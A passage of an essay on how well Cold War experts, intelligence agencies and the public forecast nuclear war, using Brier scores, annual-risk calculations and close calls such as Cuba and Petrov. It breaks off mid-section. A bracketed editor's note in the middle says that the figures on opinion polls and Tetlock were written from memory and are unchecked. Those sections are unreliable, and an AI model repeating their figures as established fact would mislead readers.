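Snow called nuclear explosions within ten years a certainty, and Morgenthau saw no way to prevent a third world war. Experts who were asked for a probability, or who answered a question written by someone else, were usually much less pessimistic. In 1963 and 1964 a panel at the RAND Corporation gave a major war a 10% chance within ten years. From 1952 onward, American intelligence agencies called a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely, though they had been badly alarmed in 1950. The public seems to have been more pessimistic than either the panel or the agencies, though opinion polls are hard to convert into probabilities.

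Mueller quotes a more extreme forecast from a scientist who in 1974 told people to expect a nuclear explosion that would "kill a lot of people" once every four or five years. At that rate, three or four such explosions would be expected by the end of the Cold War and at least ten by 2026. Even at one every five years, the chance of seeing none by then was about 1 in 30,000, so this forecast was wrong.

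### The RAND panel

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, collected the RAND odds with the Delphi technique, which pools expert opinion without a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organizers then send everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for unusual ones, and ask the experts to reconsider. The procedure spares them the pressure of a persuasive speaker or a famous colleague.

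The study had six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 took part. Just over half of the participants worked for RAND as staff or consultants, and the others included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Only one of the 82 was a military officer.

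The odds of war came only from the war prevention panel, which returned 18 questionnaires in the first round and 17 in the last. Its participation figures imply that 32 people took part, of whom 17 answered only once and six answered in all four rounds.

The panel estimated the chance of "another major war" in June 1963 and again in January 1964. These are the medians:

| Estimate | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
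|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | 10% | Probably 25% |
| January 1964 | 10% | 20% |
| January 1964, if governments vigorously pursued the measures each expert favored | About 2.5% | About 6% |

Gordon and Helmer put the probability of war within 25 years at 25% in their summary but at 20% in their comments on the results. They write that the estimates fell between the two rounds, so the higher figure most likely dates from June and the lower one from January. None of the people who answered both times raised their ten-year estimate, and the typical respondent cut it by a fifth. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed between the rounds, and Gordon and Helmer think that events in that period had made the respondents more optimistic.

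The body of the report doesn't define "major war", but Gordon and Helmer use much the same odds for a "third world war" when they describe the world of 1984. The panel also counted the escalation of "an on-going minor war" as one way a major war could begin. Vietnam therefore doesn't fulfill the forecast, because it never grew into a war between the great powers. The war didn't have to be nuclear to count, although a third world war in the 1960s almost certainly would have been.

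Asked how such a war would start, the experts on average gave 45% to the escalation of a political crisis, 37% to the escalation of a smaller war, 11% to inadvertence and 7% to a surprise attack in quiet times. Combined with the 10% median, this implies a chance of under 1% in ten years for such a surprise attack. Wohlstetter, also at RAND, had based his 1958 argument on surprise attack, and Snow had worried about accidents. The panel thought both were less likely than an escalating political crisis.

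### How far prevention would help

The panel proposed 42 ways to make war less likely. The ones it rated most desirable were larger Western conventional forces, better protected command systems, and weapons that could survive an attack and strike back later but were useless for a surprise attack. World courts and a stronger United Nations ranked lower, and unilateral American steps toward disarmament ranked last.

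With the favored measures in place, the median estimate of the chance of war fell by 75% over ten years and by 70% over 25 years. The typical expert cut his or her own estimate by much less, 25% and 33%. An example shows how both can be true. Suppose three experts put the chance of war at 2%, 10% and 40% without the measures, and at 2%, 2.5% and 30% with them. The median falls from 10% to 2.5%, a drop of 75%, but the individual cuts are 0%, 75% and 25%, so the median cut is 25%. The smaller figures are the better measure of the experts' faith in prevention.

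One panelist objected that a published forecast of war can defeat itself, because people act on the warning. Gordon and Helmer answered that a forecaster can allow for this. Let f(x) be the true chance of war once people have heard that experts put it at x. An honest forecast is then a number x₀ for which

f(x₀) = x₀

For example, suppose that the chance of war would be 30% if experts announced that there was no danger, and that each ten points they add to the announced figure lowers the true chance by five points. Then f(x) = 0.30 − 0.5x, and the only consistent forecast is 20%. An expert who announces 80% is exaggerating, even though the warning does some good, because the formula would put the true chance at or near zero. Saying that people listened is therefore a weak defense of someone who confidently predicted war, because a forecaster who expected people to listen should have stated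 a lower probability.

Gordon and Helmer admitted that some experts might still "play politics" and give the answer they thought would do the most good. But the panel's figures don't look like propaganda for either side. Gordon and Helmer called a 20% chance of war "clearly intolerable".

### Scoring the panel

No major war had broken out by January 1974 or January 1989, when the panel's two periods ended. Each Brier score below is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The last two forecasters are imaginary.

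| Forecast | Probability of war | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, 10 years | 10% | 0.01 |
| Panel, 25 years, January 1964 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Panel, 25 years, as in the summary | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Panel, 25 years, with preventive measures | 6% | 0.0036 |
| A confident pessimist | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Someone who thought war impossible | 0% | 0 |

The panel did far better than the pessimist who put the chance of war at 95%. A scorer who only checks whether the predicted event happened would mark both as failed. That makes no sense for the panel, which had said peace was nine times as likely as war over ten years and four times as likely over 25.

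But the table doesn't show that the panel was well calibrated. Checking calibration, the match between stated odds and how often events happen, takes dozens of separate events. The war panel's forecasts cover only one, or at most two that overlap, because the 25-year period includes the first ten years. The person who thought war was impossible also gets the best score in the table, even though that view may have been dangerously wrong.

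Ten years of peace count heavily against the pessimist but barely help distinguish a 10% risk of war per decade from a 1% risk. A reader who initially thought those two figures equally likely would need 31 consecutive peaceful decades to become 95% sure of the lower one, assuming the risk stayed constant.

Many of the other five panels' predictions can now be checked, and they were not especially accurate. The panels expected a permanent base on the moon by 1984, controlled fusion power by about 1986 and people on Mars by 2000. They predicted a world population of 4.3 billion in 1984, when it was about 4.8 billion. These panels had different members and answered different questions, so their errors are weak evidence about the war panel's accuracy, but they are a reason not to trust a median simply because a careful procedure produced it.

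The panel's answers do show what a group of informed people believed. The medians imply a risk of around 1% a year, about half the 2% that Kahn used as an illustration. Three years after Snow's speech and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the median expert thought that the next generation would probably escape a major war.

### American intelligence and the deliberate attack

American intelligence agencies had to answer a narrower question, whether the Soviet leaders meant to start a general war. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff, who worked on such estimates in the CIA, traces the agencies' answers from the beginning of the Cold War.

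The gloomiest answers date from 1950, when war broke out in Korea. In November the agencies wrote of a "grave danger of war" and thought that Soviet strength relative to the West would peak in about 1952. In December, with Chinese troops driving the Americans back, they wrote that nobody could disregard the possibility that Moscow had already decided on general war. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, put the "moment of maximum danger" eight months ahead, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013), a summary of research by the historian Matthew Connelly and his students.

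That phrase meant the time when the Soviet Union would feel strong enough to attack, so it is closer to a forecast of capability than of war. American planners first worried most about 1952, then about 1954, and later about the early 1960s. Garthoff notes that the agencies' worst-case estimates of Soviet strength were usually for a year and a half or two years ahead, and that the dangerous date moved later as it approached.

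The agencies were calmer in January 1952, when they judged it "unlikely" in *Likelihood of the Deliberate Initiation of Full-Scale War by the USSR* that the Kremlin would deliberately begin a general war that year. They reasoned that war would certainly devastate the Soviet Union and might destroy the Soviet system, while Moscow still had less dangerous ways to gain ground, especially in Asia. They thought Moscow would probably strike first only if it believed that a Western attack was imminent or that the military balance was turning permanently against it.

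Later estimates were firmer. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* for 1958 to 1963, the agencies wrote that the Soviet leaders had "no intention of deliberately initiating general war". *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (March 1963) described deterring such a war as one of the main aims of Soviet military policy.

This is a good record on the question asked, and the evidence for it goes beyond the fact that no war came. After the Cold War, historians could search Soviet archives for plans to attack the United States by surprise, and The Wilson Quarterly reports that they found none. Archives like these make it possible to check a forecast about intentions even when the event never happens. They also showed that the Soviets had assumed the Americans would be the aggressors. If each side expects the other to strike first, a war can start that neither planned.

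In the 1952 estimate, the agencies called a war that Moscow started deliberately "unlikely", but they also wrote of a "continuing grave danger" of a general war that Moscow did not intend. Quoting either phrase alone is misleading, because "unlikely" makes the agencies sound relaxed and "grave danger" makes them sound as pessimistic as Snow.

They were much worse at counting weapons. In December 1957 they thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. Garthoff explains that intelligence officers leaned toward the worst plausible case because they thought underestimating a threat could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only waste money. Such a number is a safety margin, and it will score badly as a forecast even if it was prudent.

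### What "serious possibility" meant

A Brier score needs a numerical probability, so it can't be computed from phrases like "unlikely" or "grave danger" alone. Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered by accident how differently people can interpret such phrases. His *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an estimate of March 1951 in which the agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds.

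Kent then asked the members of his own board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the others in between. He wondered whether their agreement on wording had hidden similar differences in every estimate for the past five months.

He and a colleague drew up a chart to fix the meanings:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
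|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", and warned readers that it still left about one chance in four. He wanted "possible" to be used without "serious" or "distinct", and to mean only that the event was neither certain nor impossible. The chart never became official. Kent blamed colleagues he called "poets", who thought such rules gave language a false precision and liked using phrases such as "may well" to hint at odds they could not defend.

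A scorer can handle hedged wording by calculating the score at both ends of the range of probabilities the words allow. If the verdict is the same across that range, the vagueness doesn't matter. A useful benchmark is 0.25, the score that a forecast of 50% always gets.

| Wording | Event | Range of odds | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious possibility", 1951 | Attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 | 20% to 80% | 0.04 to 0.64 |
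| "Unlikely", 1952 | Deliberate Soviet general war in 1952 | 20% to 40% | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| "Grave danger", 1952 | Unintended general war in 1952 | Unknown | Cannot be scored |

Nobody attacked Yugoslavia, so whether the board's forecast was good or bad depends on which member's interpretation we score. The 1952 forecast scores better than a coin toss anywhere in Kent's range, and better still if the agencies meant something lower, such as 5%. "Grave danger" can't be converted to a probability, because it combines how likely a war is with how terrible it would be. Most people would call a 2% chance of nuclear war a grave danger.

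Kent's figures make the 1952 estimate look gloomier than it probably was. If "unlikely" meant one chance in four every year, war would be more likely than not within three years. The agencies can hardly have meant a risk that high in the reassuring half of their estimate. The RAND panel put the combined chance of all kinds of major war at only one in ten over a decade.

[Note to the editor, to be cut once the figures are checked: none of the supplied pages covers opinion polls or Tetlock, so the figures on both below are from memory and need checking before publication.]

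Abbot Smith, one of Kent's colleagues, tried to calculate a success rate for all the agencies' estimates and gave up. He estimates in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (Smith 1969) that a full audit would cover at least 25,000 judgments, most of them too easy to be worth counting. Many others depended on conditions that were never met. Smith took "probably" to mean about 60%, while Kent took it to mean 75%, so a failed forecast using the word would score 0.36 on Smith's reading and 0.56 on Kent's.

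Smith also found that important readers ignored the hedges. In September 1962 the agencies discussed at length whether Moscow would put missiles in Cuba, but never quite wrote that it probably would not. Robert Kennedy later recalled that they had ruled it out "without reservation".

### What the public expected

Pollsters asked about war throughout the Cold War, but they changed the event and the deadline in their questions so often that the answers don't form a single series.

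| Date | People asked | Event | Share expecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1940s | Americans | Another world war within 25 or 30 years | Usually over half, at times about three-quarters |
| 1977 | Western Europeans | World war within 10 years | About one in seven |
| April 1980 | Western Europeans | World war within 10 years | About one in three |
| 1981 | Americans | Nuclear war within 10 years | About 47% |
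| 1984 | Americans | All-out nuclear war within 10 years | About 38% |

All these deadlines have passed without the event. The European figures come from the Eurobarometer, a regular survey for the European Community that asked people to rate the chance on a scale. The jump between them followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Gallup asked the 1981 question and offered answers from "very likely" to "very unlikely".

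The 47% is the share of Americans who called nuclear war likely, not the probability they gave it. If every American had put the chance at 40%, nobody would have called war likely. If "likely" meant 75% and "unlikely" meant 25%, the average estimate was roughly 49%. If the words meant 60% and 10%, it was roughly 34%. Both figures are several times the RAND panel's 10%, though the panel had answered in a calmer year.

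Polls about worry also don't belong in a record of forecasts, because fearing a war is different from expecting one. In 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer's interviewers asked thousands of Americans what they worried about most. Only about 8% mentioned world problems, including war, and most talked about money, health and their families. The historian Paul Boyer reports that the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1964.

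### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert forecasts in the mid-1980s, after serving on a committee on the prevention of nuclear war. He had noticed that neither liberals nor conservatives foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, and that both could explain afterward why the reforms proved them right.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports on 284 experts who gave more than 80,000 probabilities for political and economic events. Unlike nuclear war, these events were common enough to test calibration. About 15% of the events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. The worst forecasters explained everything with one big idea. Experts whom the media often consulted also tended to be more overconfident, which may partly explain why the famous quotations are gloomier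 than the RAND medians.

Tetlock also recorded how experts defended their failed forecasts. Some said they were wrong only about the timing. Others said the event they predicted had almost happened. For example, some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power later stressed how close the coup of August 1991 had come to succeeding. Still others said that the conditions attached to their forecasts had not been met, that an outside shock had intervened, or that they had made the right mistake because it was safer to exaggerate the threat.

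Nuclear pessimists can use all of these defenses, and some are sound. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, so the claim that "it almost happened" has some basis for 1962. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defenses so unevenly. Those who had been right seldom said that they had almost been wrong. He also asked some experts in advance how much they would change their minds if their forecasts turned out wrong. Those whose forecasts did turn out wrong changed their minds much less than they had said they would.

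## Close calls and what decades without nuclear war show about the risk

Cold War pessimists often conflated two claims, that nuclear war will happen and that it has a substantial chance of happening each year. Robert McNamara made the first kind of claim late in life. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who also studies nuclear risk, quotes him from a 2003 documentary as saying that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations." McNamara set no deadline, so peace alone cannot refute him. The second claim gives a rough annual probability, and each year without nuclear war is evidence about how high that probability is.

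### The annual-risk calculation

Let p be the annual risk of nuclear war, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − p. If p never changes, the chance of getting through two years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for T years it is

P(no war in T years) = (1 − p)^T

The table applies this to the 81 years since August 1945.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
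|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the odds against the world avoiding one until now would have been about 5,000 to 1. At 1% a year, avoiding nuclear war would have been only slightly less likely than having one.

A likelihood ratio divides the chance of the evidence on one view by its chance on another. The decades without nuclear war were about 42 times as likely at an annual risk of 0.5% as at 5%. A reader who began with even odds between the two should now favor 0.5% by about 98 to 2. A reader who began 100 to 1 in favor of 5% should still favor 5%, but only by about 70 to 30.

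The same evidence barely separates an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who started at even odds would move to 60 to 40 in favor of the lower figure, and it would take about 585 years in total without nuclear war to make that reader 95% sure of it. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore strong evidence against pessimists who thought the annual risk was high, but very weak evidence against those who thought it was around 1%.

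Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use a conventional statistical test. It rejects any annual risk so high that the years without nuclear war would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. They count only the 37 years from 1975, when the warning systems they study were in place, and get an upper limit of 8% a year. They admit that many readers will find this limit too high to be useful. Counting all 81 years without nuclear war lowers it to 3.6%.

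### When the risk changes from year to year

The danger of nuclear war was not the same in October 1962 as in 1995. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes each nuclear-armed state as having an inclination to use its weapons, which rises in a crisis, and a threshold that this inclination must cross before the state uses them. Both change with events and with who is in office.

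A scorer can allow for this by giving each year its own risk and multiplying the yearly chances of peace together. Suppose the risk was 30% in 1962 and 0.3% in every other year. The chance of getting through all 81 years is then 55%, about the same as with a constant risk of 0.7% a year. If the risk was concentrated in 1962, then 2027 should be quite safe without a crisis and very dangerous with one like Cuba, whereas under a constant risk it would be as dangerous as any other year. Eight decades of peace limit how much total risk the world could plausibly have run, but they don't show when it ran that risk or how much remains.

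Baum and colleagues also consider the crudest estimate, which counts the Second World War as the one nuclear war in the 72 years up to when they wrote. They reject this as a guide because the United States was the only country with the bomb in 1945 and had no reason to fear retaliation, and because the first invention of nuclear weapons cannot happen again. Their other objections include near misses, which might mean that the true rate is higher than the count of wars suggests, and the observer selection effect, which matters little here because most nuclear wars would leave people to record them.

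### A forecast of explosions every four or five years

Mueller quotes a scientist who expected a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years, but the scientist was not talking about war between states. The quotation comes from John McPhee's *The Curve of Binding Energy* (1974), which is about Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos bomb designer who feared that a small group could steal nuclear material from private industry and build a bomb.

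McPhee quotes the remark among comments from unnamed chemists, physicists and engineers, which he says are "assembled but not invented". One could imagine hundreds of explosions a year in the worst case. Another thought bomb damage "vastly exaggerated", and a third said that moving a homemade bomb would take cranes. McPhee adds that only a small proportion of nuclear professionals shared Taylor's sense of urgency. In his preface, Mueller places the remark between Kahn's on the arms race and Morgenthau's on a third world war, and does not mention that it came from a discussion of theft.

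The forecast was still wrong. It gave no deadline, but its stated rate was specific enough to test. If events happen at random at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). At one explosion every five years, that chance had fallen to 5% by 1989. The scientist may have meant the rate to apply only once the nuclear industry had grown as much as Taylor expected, with hundreds of times more weapons-grade material in existence. Even counting from 1990, the chance of no explosion by 2026 is about 1 in 1,300.

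At a much lower rate, averaging one such explosion every fifty years, the chance of none between 1974 and 2026 would have been 35%. The record therefore refutes this scientist's forecast but does not show that Taylor was wrong to worry.

### Cuba, 1962

Counting only nuclear wars uses very little of the available history. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A long run of tails leaves the chance of heads hard to estimate, but an observer can learn more by watching how the coin lands and whether it ever teetered on its edge. Close calls, the incidents that might have led to a nuclear war or explosion but did not, are worth studying for the same reason. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the one actual nuclear war.

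The best-known estimate of the risk of war in the Cuban missile crisis is Kennedy's, between one in three and even. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, contrasts it with the 1% reportedly given by McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser who worked through the crisis with him. Peace was the likelier outcome on either estimate, at 58% using the middle of Kennedy's range and 99% using Bundy's figure, so the peaceful outcome favors Bundy's estimate by only 1.7 to 1. The two men may also have meant different events. Theodore Sorensen, the Kennedy aide who recorded the president's remark, wrote of the Soviets going all the way to war, and a war over Cuba could have remained conventional.

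Historians also disagree about what happened at sea. American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, which Baum and colleagues take from a 2002 Russian book, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In an account published in 2007, Arkhipov helped to calm the commander, who was never close to firing. Tegmark (2015) writes in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that Arkhipov may have single-handedly stopped a nuclear attack, but this claim depends on the first account.

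Accounts of the Cuban missile crisis disagree about whether Soviet forces went on alert. Mueller writes that they never went on even a demonstration alert, whereas Barrett and colleagues write that they were on alert for almost the same 30 days as American forces. The disagreement matters because Mueller uses the calm Soviet posture as evidence that Khrushchev was determined to avoid war. His other evidence is better. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy during the crisis that he had been through two world wars and knew how they end, and Kennedy, who had been reading about how Europe stumbled into war in 1914, was determined not to repeat it.

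### Goldsboro, 1961

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it without exploding. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* quotes a declassified report that concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, and that the bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert. McNamara attributed the escape to "the failure of two wires to cross".

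If a bomb had exploded at Goldsboro, Snow's forecast of a nuclear explosion would have come true within about a month of his speech. The explosion would have been a terrible accident, but not a war, and it might not have led to one. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts how an accidental explosion would change their forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median change was zero. Roughly 15% of participants would have lowered their forecasts, some because they thought the accident would frighten governments into taking more care.

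Official accounts of such accidents often contradict each other. Wellerstein (2014), in *Accidents and the bomb*, finds a simple explanation in the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons safety. The engineers responsible for safety worked at the Sandia laboratory, far from the Air Force officers who handled the bombs. The engineers had found that in some weapons a fire could melt the solder on a circuit board and connect the batteries to the firing switch, which would start the detonation process as if a crew had dropped the bomb on purpose. The officers believed the weapons were safe, and the Air Force eventually stopped telling Sandia about every accident.

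Wellerstein compares this with a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found in arguments over missile accuracy. The people most confident in a technology are often those who rely on it but didn't build it, while its builders and complete outsiders have more doubts. Wellerstein concludes that the bombs were less dangerous than the most alarming accounts suggest, but dangerous enough to worry their designers.

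### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

In November 1979, screens at the American air defense command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. But the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, and officers soon called off the alert. The following year, a faulty computer chip twice produced false counts of incoming missiles.

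On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had no hard evidence, but the system was only months old, he thought it made no sense for the United States to attack with only five missiles, and he had "a funny feeling" in his gut. Investigators later found that sunlight had triggered the alarm. Most of what outsiders know about the night comes from interviews with Petrov, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

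Less than two months later, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer. Lundgren believes Soviet leaders thought it might be cover for a real attack. The historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of the former Soviet bloc, has since argued that they had no such fear.

### Danger, luck or working safeguards

Tegmark treats the number of close calls as proof that the risk is above zero. Few people would dispute that, but it is harder to say how far above zero the risk is. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had. Baum and colleagues cite both but decline to judge how close the incidents came, so they give no probability of war.

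A longer list of close calls does not necessarily mean greater danger. Lundgren reports that Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, listed 20 American mishaps, guessed that the Soviet side had as many, and suggested that each might have had a 1% or even 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. The chance of getting through all 40 without a nuclear war would be 67% at 1% each, but only 1.5% at 10% each. The absence of nuclear war therefore makes the 10% figure hard to believe, just as it does a high annual risk. If historians discovered 40 more mishaps, the 10% figure would be even harder to believe.

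Statistics from the American warning system support the view that the safeguards worked. Barrett and colleagues describe a process in which officers confer when one type of sensor reports a possible attack, hold a second conference if another type confirms it, and bring the president into a third if they still take the threat seriously. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 999 conferences of the first kind and six of the second. None of the third kind is known to have happened in the United States. The only known case of a leader on either side considering an immediate launch came in 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase with the launch codes.

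But these figures come almost entirely from calm periods. Barrett and colleagues explain that in a crisis, American officers would have needed a report from only one type of sensor to be highly confident that an attack was under way, and might have taken a sensor's failure for sabotage. The system's success at filtering out false alarms in years when nobody expected an attack is limited evidence of how it would have performed in October 1962.

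Petrov's case can count as either luck or a safeguard. The Soviet military put a person between the satellites and the leadership so that someone would use judgment, and Petrov did. But he broke standard procedure to do it, and another officer might have followed it. It seems reasonable to count having a human in the chain as a safeguard and Petrov's being on duty that night as luck.

### Turning incidents into probabilities

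Lundgren's estimate is the most ambitious attempt to use this history. He averages Kennedy's odds and Bundy's to get a 21.3% chance that the Cuban crisis would end in nuclear war. He assumes that such a war would have needed a major provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would have led to nuclear war. No provocation on that scale occurred, so he uses Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to lower the estimate to 11.5%. He then treats all the other Cold War crises as together equivalent to a second Cuban crisis. After adjusting for their peaceful outcomes too, he gets 14.3% for all the crises combined.

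For mishaps, he guesses how easily leaders could have mistaken each one for an attack and how likely they would then have been to retaliate. This gives a 34.9% chance of an accidental war. Together, the two paths give a 44.3% chance of war over the 44 years of the Cold War, or 1.3% a year.

This result depends heavily on how Lundgren classifies the 1983 alarm. He counts it as the only mishap that was mistaken for enemy action, even though Petrov reported it as false. Without that incident, his figure for mishaps falls to 14.6%, and the combined figure falls to about 27%, or 0.7% a year. The dispute over Able Archer matters much less, because leaving out the exercise lowers the mishap figure only to 33.2%.

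Hellman broke the path to war into steps, much as engineers do for nuclear power plants. Baum and colleagues set out his 2008 model as a product:

annual risk = rate of initiating events × P(crisis) × P(nuclear use) × P(full-scale war)

Each probability applies only if the previous step has happened. He estimated from history that there are 0.06 initiating events a year and that a third of them grow into a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He had no history for the last two steps, so he used a range of 10% to 50% for each. The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from those two steps.

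Barrett and colleagues studied only inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side retaliates against an attack that isn't real. They ran their model 10,000 times with different assumptions and got a median annual risk of 0.9% and a mean of 2%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%.

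Barrett and colleagues had to estimate how often a leader would launch on a false alarm from almost no cases. They started by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updated on the record. If the Norwegian rocket is the only case, the average estimate after one decision not to launch is still one in three, which reflects a lack of evidence more than anything known about leaders. They acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but they also leave out many ways a war could begin.

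### Expert surveys

Forecasters can also estimate the risk directly, without a model. Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 nuclear experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term political questions), and 10% in a sample of the American public. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

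Those who gave high figures cited tension between nuclear powers, new weapons technology and weakening arms control. Those who gave low figures cited deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the absence of nuclear use since 1945. That absence only weakly supports the low figures. The experts' 5% works out at about 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' 1% at about 0.05%. At those rates, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be 82% and 96% respectively, so the record favors the superforecasters by less than 1.2 to 1.

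The table puts the estimates on a yearly basis. The older surveys are from a list that Williams and colleagues compiled.

| Estimate | Event | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lundgren, crises and mishaps | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 1.3% |
| Barrett and colleagues, model of false alarms | Inadvertent war between the US and Russia | 0.9% (median) |
| Hellman, chain of steps | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
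| Tetlock's survey, 1997, 11 experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 0.7% |
| Lugar survey, 2005, 79 experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 2.2% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022, 12 experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 0.11% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024, experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 0.05% |

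Much of the spread among the forecasts comes from differences in the events they predict. A single bomb on a military base would fulfill the 1997 forecast but not the 2024 one. Most of the figures are also far too low for the decades without nuclear war to rule out.

Only the survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office has reached its deadline. Its median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack by 2015, which earns a Brier score of 0.04 because no attack happened. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire's design pushed the answers up. Most respondents expected terrorists to carry out the attack, so nuclear terrorism still worried experts thirty years after McPhee wrote about it, though their estimate implied about a tenth of the rate McPhee's scientist gave.

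Calling nuclear war "likely" in a poll can differ greatly from giving it a high probability. In a separate poll in February 2024, 67% of American adults called a nuclear war within ten years very or fairly likely. Yet when Williams and colleagues asked Americans for a probability over 20 years, the median answer was only 10%. Some of the gap arises because Williams and colleagues asked about a much deadlier event, but the gap is still a strong reason not to read "fairly likely" as more than 50%.

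More recent work has not resolved the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) ran a pilot study of how far skilled forecasters and nuclear experts agree about nuclear use and its consequences. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* announces an article version of the 2024 survey with the same medians, 5% and 1%.

Some of the survey's other questions will be easier to score. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and the same chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by then. Such events are more common than nuclear war, so a few dozen forecasts of them could show whose judgment deserves trust.

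### Long peaces in the history of war

A long peace can also look more meaningful than it is because large wars were always rare. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tests the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson's idea that wars break out at random at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law, with many small wars and a few enormous ones.

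Clauset used records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the top quarter. There were 19 such wars up to 1939, about one every six years, and five from 1940 to 2003, about one every thirteen. When he simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. The postwar pattern would have to last about a hundred years past 2003 to be convincing evidence of a change.

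In the same model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% in any hundred years. That leaves about a 63% chance of no such war in 81 years, so even at the old rate there would probably have been no third world war.

Clauset concludes only that any change in the overall rate of wars after 1945 was not dramatic. His data cover all wars between states, most of which did not involve two great powers, so the danger of war between Washington and Moscow could have fallen a great deal without visibly changing the total. His result is a good answer to the claim that the long peace proves the world became safer, but it is not evidence that nuclear war was likely.

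### Why no nuclear war has happened

Baum and colleagues divide nuclear wars into those that a state starts knowingly and those that it starts because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. The yearly rate of nuclear war is the sum of the two:

λ = (rate of threats × P(first strike, given a threat)) + (rate of false beliefs × P(launch, given a false belief))

The usual explanations of the peace apply to different parts of this sum, which is one reason why their defenders talk past each other.

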